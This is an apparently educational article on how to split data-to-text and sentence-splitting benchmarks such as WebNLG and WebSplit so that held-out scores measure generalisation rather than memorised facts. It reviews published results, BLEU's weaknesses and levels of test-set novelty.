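# Splitting datasets to measure generalisation in natural-language generation, and telling memorisation from ability

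## What a held-out score is meant to show

Natural-language generation is the branch of computer science that builds programs to write text, such as a weather report from sensor readings, a summary of a news story, or an answer to a question. Most current systems learn from examples, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are collections of examples with an agreed way of scoring the output. People usually take a good score as a sign of generalisation, meaning that a system does the task correctly on inputs that differ from its training examples in some stated way. A good score can also come from memorisation, where the system retrieves text or facts that it stored during training and uses the input as little more than a cue. Generation benchmarks often separate the two poorly, because the same people, places and facts appear in both the training and test examples.

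### Training, development and test data

Benchmark builders usually divide their examples into training, development and test data. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training data. The researcher uses the development data to make the choices the algorithm doesn't, such as how large the model should be, how long to train it and which version to keep. The researcher sets the test data aside until the end, and the model's score on them is its held-out score. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, presents this division as the one trick the whole field depends on.

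Researchers need separate development data for tuning. A researcher who tries forty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted that choice to the test examples, even though no algorithm trained on them. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a page in an online textbook from the French computing laboratory LORIA, therefore rules out using the test sample for either training or tuning.

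The reason lies in what the average test score estimates. Suppose the test set holds n examples, each an input x with a correct output y, and a loss ℓ measures how far the output f(x) of a model f falls short. The test error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The test error on those n examples matters mainly as an estimate of the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over everything that the source of the examples could produce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for this estimate to be sound. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training or tuning on them. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that knowing one gives no information about the next. And there must be enough examples for the average loss to be stable.

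A held-out score applies to one particular population. A random split, which assigns each example to a part by chance, determines that population even if nobody chose it deliberately. If we have 1,000 short biographies of fifty astronauts, twenty for each, and randomly choose 800 for training and 200 for testing, then almost certainly every astronaut in the test data is also in the training data. The score may still be a good estimate of how the model will do on another biography of one of those fifty people, but not of how it will do on a biography of a fifty-first astronaut. To support a claim about astronauts in general, we would have to sample astronauts independently, rather than biographies.

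More generally, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the conclusion as following logically from the measurement together with some further assumptions. The conditions above cover only the narrow conclusion about more examples of the same kind. Anyone drawing a wider conclusion has to state it, list its assumptions, find evidence for them and limit the claim to what that evidence supports. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) goes further and recommends testing generative models only on items that are not too similar to any training example. That seems right for claims about novel inputs, though "too similar" is undefined until someone specifies the kind of similarity.

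Researchers often get even the narrow version wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed fields that use machine learning and found 17 in which information had leaked from test data into training, affecting 294 papers. Their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists eight types of leakage, the first of which is failure to separate the training and test sets cleanly.

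### The tasks, the score and the models

In data-to-text generation, a system takes a set of structured records and writes a text that expresses them. The records are usually facts in the form of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Alan Bean, birthDate, 1932-03-15). The subject is an entity, meaning a person, place, work or other thing that a text can be about. The object is another entity or a value such as a date. Given (Trane, location, Ireland) and (Trane, numberOfEmployees, 29000), a system might write "Trane has its base in Ireland and employs 29,000 people."

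In *Split and Rephrase*, Narayan, Gardent and colleagues (2017) defined sentence splitting as turning one complex sentence into several shorter ones with the same meaning. For example, "John Clancy leads Birmingham, where the architect John Madin was born" could become "John Clancy leads Birmingham. The architect John Madin was born there." Summarisation shortens a document and keeps its main content. In open-domain question answering, a system answers factual questions on any subject without being given a passage that contains the answer, so it has to search a large collection of documents or rely on what it stored in training.

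Recall is therefore a legitimate part of question answering. In the other tasks, the input already contains the content to be expressed. According to the documentation for GEM's *web_nlg*, the best-known data-to-text dataset, the goal is to verbalise "all and only" the input facts, so the output should not add other facts, even true ones.

Free text is hard to score because many different texts can be right. BLEU, a metric from machine-translation research, measures how much an output overlaps with one or more human-written reference texts by counting matching runs of one to four words. Scores range from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in some papers). Against the reference "Alan Bean was born on March 15 1932", an output with "16" in place of "15" matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 runs of three and 3 of 5 runs of four. The geometric mean of those fractions gives a BLEU of about 71, even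 though the output gets the birth date wrong. In practice, evaluators pool the counts over the whole test set and penalise outputs that are too short.

Many of the systems are encoder-decoder models: neural networks in which an encoder turns the input into arrays of numbers and a decoder writes the output from them, one word at a time. Rare names give such a network trouble, because it has had little practice at producing them. A copy mechanism deals with this by letting the decoder place words from the input directly in the output. In the version that Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested, the probability of writing a word w is

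P(w) = p · V(w) + (1 − p) · A(w),

where V(w) is the probability of w under the decoder's own vocabulary, A(w) is the share of the decoder's attention that falls on w in the input, and the network computes the weight p afresh at every step.

Delexicalisation replaces names and values with placeholders before training, so that (Bakso, country, Indonesia) becomes (FOOD, country, COUNTRY), and restores the originals in the output. This example comes from *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017), which used a program that replaced only exact matches. The program left "noodles" in the text about bakso, an Indonesian dish, because the input had "noodle".

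A pre-trained language model is a network that has learned to predict the text in a very large general collection before anyone trains it on the task. *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* (2022), for instance, took a pre-trained encoder-decoder and trained it further on data-to-text examples, feeding the facts to the encoder and taking the text from the decoder. Such a model may have stored Alan Bean's birth date before it receives its first data-to-text example.

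### Many inputs from few facts

That experiment used the WebNLG dataset, which is also the source of much of the evidence on overlap between training and test data. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues built WebNLG from DBpedia, a database of facts about millions of entities, taken from the structured parts of Wikipedia (*Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, 2017).

They began with categories such as astronauts, buildings and universities. For each category, a program collected up to 500 entities and followed their links to a depth of five. It then estimated which relations tend to occur together, and used those estimates to pick connected sets of one to seven facts that would make a coherent short text.

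Crowdworkers wrote three sentences for each single fact. For a larger input, they merged the sentences for its separate facts into a natural-sounding text, and the researchers again collected three versions. Other workers then gave five judgements on whether each merged text was fluent, grammatical and faithful to the data. The researchers rejected any text that received three negative answers on one criterion, which removed 8.7% of the corpus.

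The procedure is careful, and the close match between facts and text makes the dataset attractive. But the procedure also creates overlap at nearly every step. The program draws many small sets from the same few entities. The first round of selection produced 663 distinct inputs about astronauts from 74 entities and 38 relations. A fact can therefore occur alone and again inside larger inputs. Alan Bean's birth date is one input by itself and also part of a five-fact input with his nationality, university and birthplace, and the year NASA selected him. The wording can recur as well, because the long texts were made from the short ones.

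Version 2 of WebNLG is larger but similar. Shimorina and Gardent count 373 relations, 732 subjects and 2,916 objects, which combine into about 16,000 distinct inputs, with 12,876 for training, 1,619 for development and 1,600 for testing. There are roughly 42,900 texts, so on average each subject has 22 inputs and each input has between two and three texts. Each input is a set of facts, and no set occurs in more than one part of the official split, but a single fact may occur in all three. Gardent and colleagues ran a challenge on an earlier version, and part of its test set came from categories also used in training. In that part, 342 of 343 subjects and 1,011 of 1,033 objects had already occurred in the training or development data.

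Other datasets resemble WebNLG in this respect. Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent (2017), in *Analysing Data-To-Text Generation Benchmarks*, counted the components of several others, and Shimorina and Gardent give figures for E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions.

| Dataset | Distinct inputs | Relations | Subjects | Texts per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG version 2 | 16,095 | 373 | 732 | 2.7 |
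| E2E (restaurants) | 6,039 | 8 | 34 | 8.1 |
| RNNLG (laptops) | 12,527 | 34 | 123 | 1.0 |
| ImageDesc (picture descriptions) | 77 | 16 | 33 | 15.1 |
| WikiBio (sample of biographies) | 16,317 | 2,367 | 16,317 | 1 |

Several texts per input help with scoring, because an output can match any of them. But splitting the data by shuffling input-text pairs instead of inputs can put the same input in both the training and held-out sets. With fifteen texts per input and four-fifths of the pairs going to training, this would happen to about 96% of inputs.

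However, a small pool of names does not always lead a model to memorise facts about them. E2E combines restaurant names and attributes freely, so the same restaurant can have a high customer rating in one input and a low one in another. Shimorina and Gardent point out that this leaves little to memorise about any particular restaurant. WebNLG's facts, by contrast, come from the real world and stay the same across inputs, so a name is a reliable cue for them.

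WikiBio has a different subject for every input, but nobody checked that its inputs and reference texts agree. It pairs the fact box of each Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence. When Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent had annotators compare a sample of pairs about astronauts, none matched exactly, and in 70% the sentence left out some of the data and added information from elsewhere. A model that supplied the same extra facts from memory would score higher for it.

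### Three ways to produce a right answer

A model can respond to a test input in at least three ways: by repeating a stored text, by recalling stored facts about an entity named in the input, or by verbalising the input's content. A data-to-text benchmark is supposed to measure verbalising.

Suppose the test input is (Alan Bean, birthDate, 1932-03-15), with the reference "Alan Bean was born on March 15, 1932." The training data lack this one-fact input but contain larger inputs about Bean that include the same date. A repeating model has stored whole sentences. One of the longer training texts opened with this sentence, which is likely enough when workers build long texts by merging short ones, and the name and the relation are enough for the model to reproduce it. A recalling model has stored no sentence about Bean, only a link between his name and the date. It inserts the date into a general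 pattern for births, and would do so even if the input contained no date. A verbalising model puts the input's subject, relation and object into words. All three models produce the same eight words and score a BLEU of 100, but only the verbalising model could do as well for an astronaut whom the training data never mention.

The difference also matters in use, because databases change. A model that recalls Trane's headcount from training will keep printing 29,000 after the database entry is updated to 30,000.

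Real networks may not fit neatly into one type, and a single sentence may mix a copied date with a recalled city. Recall is sometimes visible in the output, though. Shimorina and Gardent gave an encoder-decoder model without copying or delexicalisation two facts about 108 St Georges Terrace, an office tower in Perth: it has 50 floors and was completed in 1988. The model wrote that the tower cost 120 million Australian dollars. The input contains no price, so a network trained only on WebNLG could only have got one from its training data. The error is easy to see because the recalled fact doesn't match the input. If the price had been required, the same recall would have counted as a correct answer. Sentence splitting has the same problem. Models trained on a benchmark that Narayan and colleagues built from WebNLG texts produced memorised facts about the people and places in a sentence.

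## A sentence-splitting model that recited facts

The WebSplit benchmark is an unusually clear example of recall being mistaken for skill. Narayan and colleagues named its sentence-splitting task split-and-rephrase, and they ruled out dropping content or simplifying the vocabulary. To split "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire and served as Chief of the Astronaut Office", a system has to find the two statements, repeat the subject and add a full stop, but it doesn't need to know anything about Alan Shepard.

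### A million examples from a few thousand sentences

The researchers assembled most of WebSplit's examples from existing texts rather than having them written as splits. WebNLG already paired sets of facts with texts, so they took every text that was a single sentence and searched for other texts whose facts added up to exactly the same set. For example, if a sentence expresses facts a, b and c, and WebNLG also has a text for a alone and another for b and c, those two texts in sequence become a split of the sentence.

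The number of such combinations grows quickly. If a sentence has five facts and WebNLG has three single-fact sentences for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 splits, not counting those that keep two facts together. The median complex sentence in WebSplit has 16 different splits, but one has 76,283. The whole dataset has 1,066,115 distinct examples.

Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase: Better Evaluation and a Stronger Baseline*, found that the dataset contains 5,544 distinct complex sentences and 9,552 distinct simple ones, describing 925 entities. The simple sentences occur 5.3 million times in total, or about 557 times each on average.

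Narayan and colleagues split the data by complex sentence rather than by example, with about 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so that no test input occurs in training. However, the training and test outputs can share simple sentences. If a training sentence expresses facts a, b and c and a test sentence expresses a, b and d, the same simple sentences for a and b are correct for both. Aharoni and Goldberg found that 89.8% of the distinct simple sentences in the test set also occur in the training set. Counting repetitions, the figure is 99.09%.

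### What a score of 77 concealed

Narayan and colleagues' plain encoder-decoder model, which received only the complex sentence, scored 48.92 BLEU. Their best system, which also received the facts behind the sentence, scored 78.77. Aharoni and Goldberg then trained plain models with one layer instead of three, without the facts or a copy mechanism, and the best of these scored 77.48. They suggest that the earlier plain model did worse because it was trained with too much dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

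On the score alone, a small network had almost caught up with a system that saw the underlying facts. But when Aharoni and Goldberg read the outputs, they found three recurring faults:

- Unsupported facts. Given the page count and ISBN of the novel *A Fortress of Grey Ice*, a model added that J.V. Jones wrote it, which is true but not in the input.
- Repeated facts. For a sentence about an address in South Africa, a model named the country's leader three times.
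- Missing facts. The same output left out the Asian South Africans whom the input mentioned.

Narayan and colleagues had already seen the first fault, which they called hallucination, and noted that it typically happened with longer inputs. Given Shepard's birthplace and his post at the Astronaut Office, their plain model left out the post and wrote that he was a test pilot born on 18 November 1923. Aharoni and Goldberg noticed that the unsupported facts all seemed to be about entities named in the input, and suspected that the model had memorised them.

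They offered several kinds of evidence, including the network's attention weights, which indicate how much each input word contributes as the decoder writes. For a sentence about the book *A Wizard of Mars*, the weights stayed mostly on the first word of the title throughout the output, with little on the author's name, the ISBN or the word "hardcover". This was one illustrative sentence, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

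They also checked the output sentences against the training data and found 1,645 of 1,693 (97%) there word for word. This shows that a model could do well by reproducing stored sentences, but not that this one did so. Because 99% of the reference sentences are also in the training data, a perfect splitter that matched the references would have had about the same rate.

The strongest evidence came from inputs that contained only a name. Given "Alan Shepard Alan Shepard Alan Shepard", the model wrote "Alan Shepard is dead. Alan Shepard was a test pilot." The input stated neither fact, so both must have come from training. Given the name of the Dutch football club AFC Ajax, repeated in the same way, the model wrote one sentence about who owns the ground Sportpark De Toekomst and another that named the manager as "Jong Ajax", which is the club's reserve team.

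The repeated-entity probe shows that the model had stored facts and that a name was enough to elicit them, but not how far the model relied on them when given a real sentence. Aharoni and Goldberg's description of the model as recognising an entity and reciting facts about it can't be quite right, because a model that used only names would have picked the wrong facts far more often than this one did. When they checked the outputs for twenty development sentences by hand, 42 of the 46 simple sentences from the 256-unit model were correct. The model probably used the whole input to choose among stored sentences, relying mainly on the name. On the original split, this worked nearly as well as splitting the input sentence.

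### A new split

Aharoni and Goldberg randomly reassigned the complex sentences to the parts of the dataset, following two rules. Every relation must occur in the training set, and every fact may occur in only one part of the data. A model would therefore have seen how English expresses a relation such as birthplace, but never the particular birthplace it had to write about. Only one simple sentence in the new test set also occurs in the training set.

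They trained plain models and models with a copy mechanism, each in three sizes, on each split. For the hand count, they took the first twenty complex sentences of each development set. They marked an output sentence as correct if it contained all the relevant information and nothing else.

| Model | BLEU, original split | BLEU, new split | Correct sentences, original split | Correct sentences, new split |
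|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 128 units | 76.56 | 5.55 | 40 of 49 | 0 |
| Plain, 256 units | 77.48 | 5.28 | 42 of 46 | 0 |
| Plain, 512 units | 75.92 | 6.68 | 36 of 49 | 0 |
| Copy, 128 units | 78.55 | 16.71 | 42 of 49 | 2 of 27 |
| Copy, 256 units | 83.73 | 23.78 | 45 of 50 | 3 of 40 |
| Copy, 512 units | 87.45 | 24.97 | 46 of 51 | 11 of 54 |
| Input returned unchanged | 55.67 | 55.66 | | |

The plain models produced no correct sentences on the new split. The largest copy model, which had set a record on the original split, got about one sentence in five right. On the original split, the 512-unit plain model had the most unsupported sentences, 12 out of 49. Aharoni and Goldberg attribute this to a larger network's greater capacity to memorise, though the 256-unit model had only two, fewer than the smallest model.

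Meanwhile, Narayan and colleagues released version 1.0 of WebSplit, which also keeps each fact in one part of the split but doesn't guarantee that every relation occurs in training. It has 1,331,515 training examples, about 50% more than the original. The 512-unit copy model scored 25.47 on it, about the same as on the new split, and 3 of its 44 sentences were correct. Aharoni and Goldberg concluded that simply adding data would not solve the task. We should expect this, since the new examples come from the same kind of recombination.

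### What BLEU rewards

The last row of the table shows a problem with the metric. A system that returns its input unchanged fails the task, yet it outscores every trained model by more than 30 points on the new split.

This is because splitting a sentence changes very little of it. Suppose the reference for the opening example is "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire. Alan Shepard served as Chief of the Astronaut Office." If we count full stops as words, 15 of the unsplit input's 16 words match the reference, as do 13 of its 15 pairs, 11 of its 14 three-word runs and 9 of its 13 four-word runs. After the penalty for being two words shorter than the reference, it scores about 72. BLEU has no term for whether the sentence was split. Narayan and colleagues warned about this in their original paper, and reported the number of output sentences and their average length alongside BLEU.

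The unchanged input is still useful as a control. It scores almost the same on both test sets, so the new one isn't simply harder to match. The new set could have been harder because it has about 27 reference splits per complex sentence, against about 147 in the original, and an output generally scores lower with fewer references.

Very low BLEU scores are also unreliable. In *Learning To Split and Rephrase From Wikipedia Edit History*, Botha, Faruqui and colleagues (2018) point out that the earlier papers averaged BLEU scores computed for each sentence. The formula breaks down when an output shares no run of four words with its references, which often happens with poor outputs. When Botha and colleagues instead pooled the counts over the whole test set, the copy model's score on version 1.0 rose from 25.5 to 30.5 with no change in its output.

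*BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) tests whether better references make BLEU more reliable. Four people split 359 Wikipedia sentences by hand to create a collection called HSplit. The unchanged inputs scored 94.63 BLEU against eight existing references that contained no splits, and the human splits scored 73.03, although raters gave the human splits 4.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Sulem and colleagues then used the human splits as references to score six splitting systems. Systems with higher BLEU tended to get lower human ratings for simplicity (a rank correlation of −0.70), and BLEU had almost no relation to preserved meaning (0.11). Six systems are too few for precise correlations, but these results show no sign that better references fix the problem.

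BLEU can therefore show that the models' outputs changed drastically between the two splits, but the hand counts are better evidence of how well the models did the task.

### Lost facts or missing words?

The new split changed more than the facts, so the fall from 75.92 to 6.68 doesn't measure how much of the original score came from memorisation. On the original split, 96.35% of the test vocabulary also occurred in training, but on the new one only 61.67% did. A plain encoder-decoder picks each output word from a fixed list compiled from its training data, so it can't write a name that isn't on the list, however well it has learned to split sentences. The plain models' zeros could therefore come either from a model that had only memorised or from a good splitter that couldn't write new names.

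The copy models are more informative, because they can take any word from the input. Copying raised the 512-unit model's score from 6.68 to 24.97, which suggests that missing words did account for part of the collapse. But most of the copy model's sentences were still wrong, and often not for lack of the right names. From an input in which Madeleine L'Engle, influenced by George Macdonald, wrote *A Severed Wasp*, it produced the statement that Macdonald wrote the book. It then added that the book is from the United States. Both names in the first sentence were available to copy, and the model joined them by the wrong relation. (Delexicalisation would be another way to take unseen words out of the comparison.)

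The new training set has 4,506 distinct complex sentences, slightly more than the original's 4,438, so a shortage of training data is not a good explanation either.

Only 25 of the 120 entities in the new test set also occur in training, although neither rule required new entities. The split therefore tests new facts mostly about new entities, and the published scores don't separate the effect of new facts from the effect of new entities. The second rule keeps every fact seen in training out of the test inputs, so a model that recites a fact it memorised in training about one of the 25 familiar entities is always wrong.

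Botha and colleagues ran a further check by changing the training data but keeping the network. They compared successive versions of Wikipedia pages and collected about a million cases in which an editor had replaced one sentence with two. Almost all the complex sentences in the resulting dataset, WikiSplit, are distinct, and its vocabulary has 633,000 items, compared with about 7,000 in WebSplit 1.0. They trained the same kind of 512-unit copy model on WikiSplit alone and tested it on WebSplit 1.0.

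| Training data | BLEU, test set | Correct sentences, development sample |
|---|---|---|
| WebSplit 1.0, Aharoni and Goldberg's model | 30.5 | 26 of 119 |
| WebSplit 1.0, one split per complex sentence | 34.2 | 32 of 100 |
| WikiSplit | 60.4 | 91 of 100 |
| Both | 62.4 | 95 of 100 |
| None (input cut in half) | 55.7 | |
| None (input unchanged) | 58.7 | |

So this kind of network can learn to split sentences. It failed when its training data repeated a few thousand sentences, but succeeded with the more varied WikiSplit data, even though 32 of 100 sampled WikiSplit examples added or lost information. The model trained on WikiSplit made 8 unsupported statements, compared with 82 for Aharoni and Goldberg's model.

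The comparison doesn't completely isolate memorisation, because WikiSplit also supplied far more words. Some of WebSplit's people and places probably occur in WikiSplit too, since WebSplit's facts come ultimately from Wikipedia. But storing whole answers would do little to help a model trained on a million different sentences. The reverse test also suggests that training on WebSplit led to memorisation. A model trained on WebSplit and given WikiSplit's sentences scored 4.2, and it described a grey-green monster as "a food found in grayish", apparently because food is one of WebSplit's categories.

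The probe and the unsupported facts are good evidence that the original models relied on stored facts, and the copy models' failures show that they had not learned to split sentences in general. But the plain model's 69-point fall overstates the effect of memorisation, because an unknown part of the fall is due to vocabulary.

The hand counts are also small. For the same copy model on version 1.0, Aharoni and Goldberg judged 7% of sentences correct and Botha and colleagues judged 22% correct, using different samples and judges. The second figure is about three times the first, but both are far below the 91% for WikiSplit.

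### Later benchmarks and current practice

Separating the facts did not make WebSplit a hard test. In *Small but Mighty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) sampled 100 complex sentences from its test set and found that nearly all could be split at a relative clause (48 sentences), the word "and" (46) or a participle such as "serving" (13). Some sentences fell into more than one group. They wrote a program with one rule for each group and no training on the task. It scored 61.3 BLEU, against 56.0 for a neural model trained on WikiSplit, and each got 64 of 100 sampled sentences right.

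This weakness differs from the one Aharoni and Goldberg found. The rules use only the input, not memorised facts, so they do perform the task on these sentences. But a good score on three sentence patterns is poor evidence of performance on any others.

Zhang and colleagues therefore made two new test sets, Wiki-BM from Wikipedia sentences and Cont-BM from legal contracts, with about 400 complex sentences each. Crowdworkers split the sentences, and other workers judged whether each result made sense, was grammatical, kept every fact, added none, and divided the sentence in the right places and enough times. The researchers kept only the splits that two judges approved on every point.

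By the same criteria, 37.3% of the neural model's outputs on Wiki-BM were correct, compared with 68.4% of the crowdworkers' splits. The model nevertheless had the higher BLEU score, 87.0 against 77.8. Varied training data had largely removed the fault that prompted the inquiry, since judges found no added facts in 99.7% of the model's outputs. The remaining faults were mostly poor grammar and bad or missing splits.

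In *BISECT*, Kim, Maddela and colleagues (2021) dealt with overlap by taking training and test sentences from different sources. They looked for places where a translator had turned one sentence into two, and machine-translated the foreign-language side into English. The training data come from web pages, news and the proceedings of the European Parliament and the United Nations. The development and test data come from the European Medicines Agency and European Union law.

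Evaluators now usually report several measures together. For example, *WikiSplit++* (Tsukagoshi, Hirao and colleagues, 2024) tested on HSplit, Wiki-BM and Cont-BM and reported the number of output sentences, the share of outputs identical to the input, and an entailment ratio. To calculate the entailment ratio, a separate model judges whether each output follows from the input. The ratio penalises recited facts even when they are true, because "Alan Shepard was a test pilot", for instance, does not follow from a statement of his birthplace.

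None of these measures is enough on its own. Returning the input unchanged had the highest BLEU on HSplit and Cont-BM in their comparison, and its entailment ratio on HSplit was 100%. Only the sentence count and the copy rate revealed that the input had not been split. Entailment in this direction also misses omissions, since a sentence with half the facts still follows from the full input.

*Split and Rephrase with Large Language Models* (Ponce, Etchegoyhen and colleagues, 2023) added a metric for large language models, the percentage of outputs that contain at least two sentences. Ponce and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 6,400 examples from student essays. Eight people then judged its splits of 100 Wiki-BM sentences. The splits added no facts in 99.5% of judgements, but kept all the original facts in only 84%. The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo and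 advised caution about its results, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its training data included the test sets.

WebSplit is still used. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Simplicity*, ran several language models on its test set and measured similarity to the input and grammatical complexity. Three graduate students then compared GPT-4o's splits with the dataset's reference splits, and on average they preferred GPT-4o's about 85% of the time. When a model's splits are better than the references, matching the references more closely doesn't improve them.

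WikiSplit always divides a sentence into two. *Rule-Based Approaches to Atomic Sentence Extraction* (2026) required finer splits, with one sentence for each state or event, so it re-split 100 of WikiSplit's complex sentences by hand into two to five parts.

Overlap can also come from how a benchmark is built. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on breaking sentences into separately checkable claims, warns that one of its test sets was built with the same conjunction-splitting logic as the system under test. A good score on that set might reflect the shared logic, so the researchers added two more test sets, of 100 and 1,000 examples, from the Wikipedia editors' splits in WikiSplit++.

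## Deciding what must be new in the test set

Aharoni and Goldberg divided the WebSplit dataset so that each fact appeared in only one part but every relation occurred in training. This suited their question, which was whether a model could split sentences without already knowing the facts in them, but other questions require dividing the data differently.

A football league might want a program that writes player profiles from its database, which has the same thirty relations every year but gains new players each season. The league needs to know whether the program works for players who weren't in the training data, but not whether it can describe other subjects, such as bridges. An encyclopedia that wants one program for all its articles needs it to handle those subjects too. A shop with a stable catalogue mainly needs the program to print today's price instead of last year's.

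The benchmark builder therefore has to state the claim before splitting anything. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, express the choice as a property τ of each example and a rule f that decides from τ whether the example may go into the test set. The test data then follow the distribution

p_test(x, y) = p(x, y | f(τ) = true),

where x is an input and y a correct text for it. For the league, τ is the set of players in the input, and f is true if none of them occurs in training.

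### Six levels of novelty

| New in the test set | Example | What a high score supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | Alan Bean's birth date and university together, after training on each separately | The model handles new selections of familiar facts | Whether it reads the facts or recalls them |
| Fact | Alan Bean's birthplace, after training on other facts about him | It can express a fact that it did not meet in training | Unfamiliar names |
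| Entity | The astronaut Nie Haisheng, after training on other astronauts | It works for more members of a familiar group | Unfamiliar relations and topics |
| Relation | A ship's christening date, after training on no christenings | It can put a relation into words from the relation's name | Unfamiliar entities, if the test has only familiar ones |
| Topic category | Films, after training on astronauts and airports | It transfers to those topics | Other sources, and which new element caused any errors |
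| Source or period | A different database, or next year's records | It works on that source or in that period | Whether any particular fact or entity was new |

Newness at one level sometimes guarantees newness at another. A new entity always brings new facts, and a new fact makes the whole input new. But a new relation can link two familiar entities, and a new domain may bring few new relations, as when a film database shares most of its relations with a book database. A new source guarantees little at the other levels, because next year's records will mostly repeat this year's. Anyone who wants a test set with new entities from a new source has to check for both.

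Hupkes and colleagues' rule is part of a taxonomy usually called GenBench. They based it on a review of 449 papers, and the published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. The taxonomy classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, how the data change, where the change comes from and the stage of training at which it occurs. New topics, sources and periods come under domain generalisation, one of six types. New facts and entities have no type of their own but probably fit best under robustness, which concerns models that learn a shortcut from their training data, because the link from a name to a stored fact is a shortcut.

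How the test data differ from the training data matters most for interpreting a score. Because p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where x is the input and y is the text, the change can be in the inputs, in the correct text for a given input, or in both. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in the inputs alone a covariate shift, as when the test set contains new astronauts but people describe them in the usual way. If the reference texts also come from a different kind of writer, the change is a full shift, and a lower score may partly reflect the new style. Their taxonomy uses "assumed shift" for studies in which nobody checked that the test data differ from the training data as claimed.

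### Seen and unseen inputs in WebNLG

The organisers of the 2020 WebNLG challenge built several levels of novelty into one English test set. As Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) report in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, the training data cover sixteen categories and the test set has three parts:

- 490 inputs with familiar entities from familiar categories
- 393 inputs with new entities from familiar categories, such as Nie Haisheng
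- 896 inputs from new categories, namely films, scientists and musical works

About sixteen systems and baselines took part, and raters judged a sample of the outputs. Among other things, they rated from 0 to 100 how far each text gave the right subject and object for the facts it expressed. The table shows these correctness ratings and the BLEU scores for some of the systems. T5 and BART are pre-trained encoder-decoder models.

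| System | BLEU: seen | BLEU: new entities | BLEU: new categories | Correctness: seen | Correctness: new entities | Correctness: new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI (T5 with a planner) | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 |
| OSU Neural NLG (T5) | 61.2 | 52.4 | 47.4 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| FBConvAI (BART) | 61.3 | 50.3 | 46.2 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| ORANGE-NLG (BART) | 59.3 | 35.8 | 23.3 | 91.5 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
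| NILC (BART) | 56.2 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 93.1 | 78.3 | 65.9 |
| RALI (hand-written templates) | 43.7 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 92.1 |
| FORGe (hand-written rules) | 43.0 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 93.6 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Human references | | | | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.2 |

On familiar inputs, NILC's correctness rating was about the same as that of the human references. On new categories, it was 28 points lower. FBConvAI started from the same pre-trained model, but its rating hardly fell. A test set with only familiar inputs would have made the two systems look almost equally correct.

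BLEU exaggerates the fall for the best systems. Amazon AI's system lost 11 BLEU points between familiar inputs and new categories, while its correctness rating moved by less than one point. FORGe lost 5 BLEU points and RALI's templates lost 8, though neither program had learned any facts from the training texts. FORGe's developers did look at those texts for ideas about wording, which may have helped it match the familiar references. Some of the lost BLEU still seems to come from how closely the output matches the references rather than from memorised facts. The rated sample has only 54, 37 and 87 inputs from the three parts, so rating differences of a point or two mean little, but NILC's fall is far larger.

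The part of the test set with new categories mixes several kinds of novelty. Only 39 of the test set's 220 relations are absent from the training and development data, so many inputs about films still use familiar relations. GEM's documentation divides the data more finely, splitting the 369 inputs with a single fact into 297 with a familiar relation and 72 with a new one. According to GEM, though, comparisons involving fewer than 100 inputs may be unreliable.

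"New entity" also needs a definition. Nie Haisheng is new, but his country, China, may well occur in training. GEM counts an input's subjects as unseen only if none of them occur in training, and it treats objects the same way. By this definition, 1,177 test inputs have only unseen subjects and objects. The two unseen parts of the test set contain 1,289 inputs in total, so at least 112 of these include a subject or object that occurs in training.

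A category that is unseen in one version of a dataset may be in the training data of a later version. The five categories that were unseen in the 2017 challenge are in the training data of the 2020 version, so a model trained on the newer data and tested on the older "unseen" part is tested on familiar categories.

That older test set still shows how much a familiar-only score can hide. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, trained several sizes of T5 on the 2017 data. The smallest scored 62.6 BLEU on familiar categories and the second largest, T5-Large, scored 63.9. On new categories, they scored 38.8 and 52.8. Raters also judged whether outputs conveyed the same information as the references. The accuracy of an earlier system, DualEnc, fell from 89.2% on familiar categories to 66% on new ones, and that of T5-Large fell only from 92% to 90%. (New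 here means new to WebNLG's training data, not necessarily to T5's pre-training data.)

Automatic checks can also become less reliable on new material. In *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models*, a T5 model scored 64 BLEU on the development set, which has only familiar categories, and 54 on the mixed test set. The researchers also used a second model to turn each output back into facts and compared these with the input. Agreement fell much further, from 90 to 54 on a scale of 100. But they had trained the second model on WebNLG too, so it may have failed to recognise some of the facts in the outputs.

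### Familiar and unfamiliar tables in ToTTo

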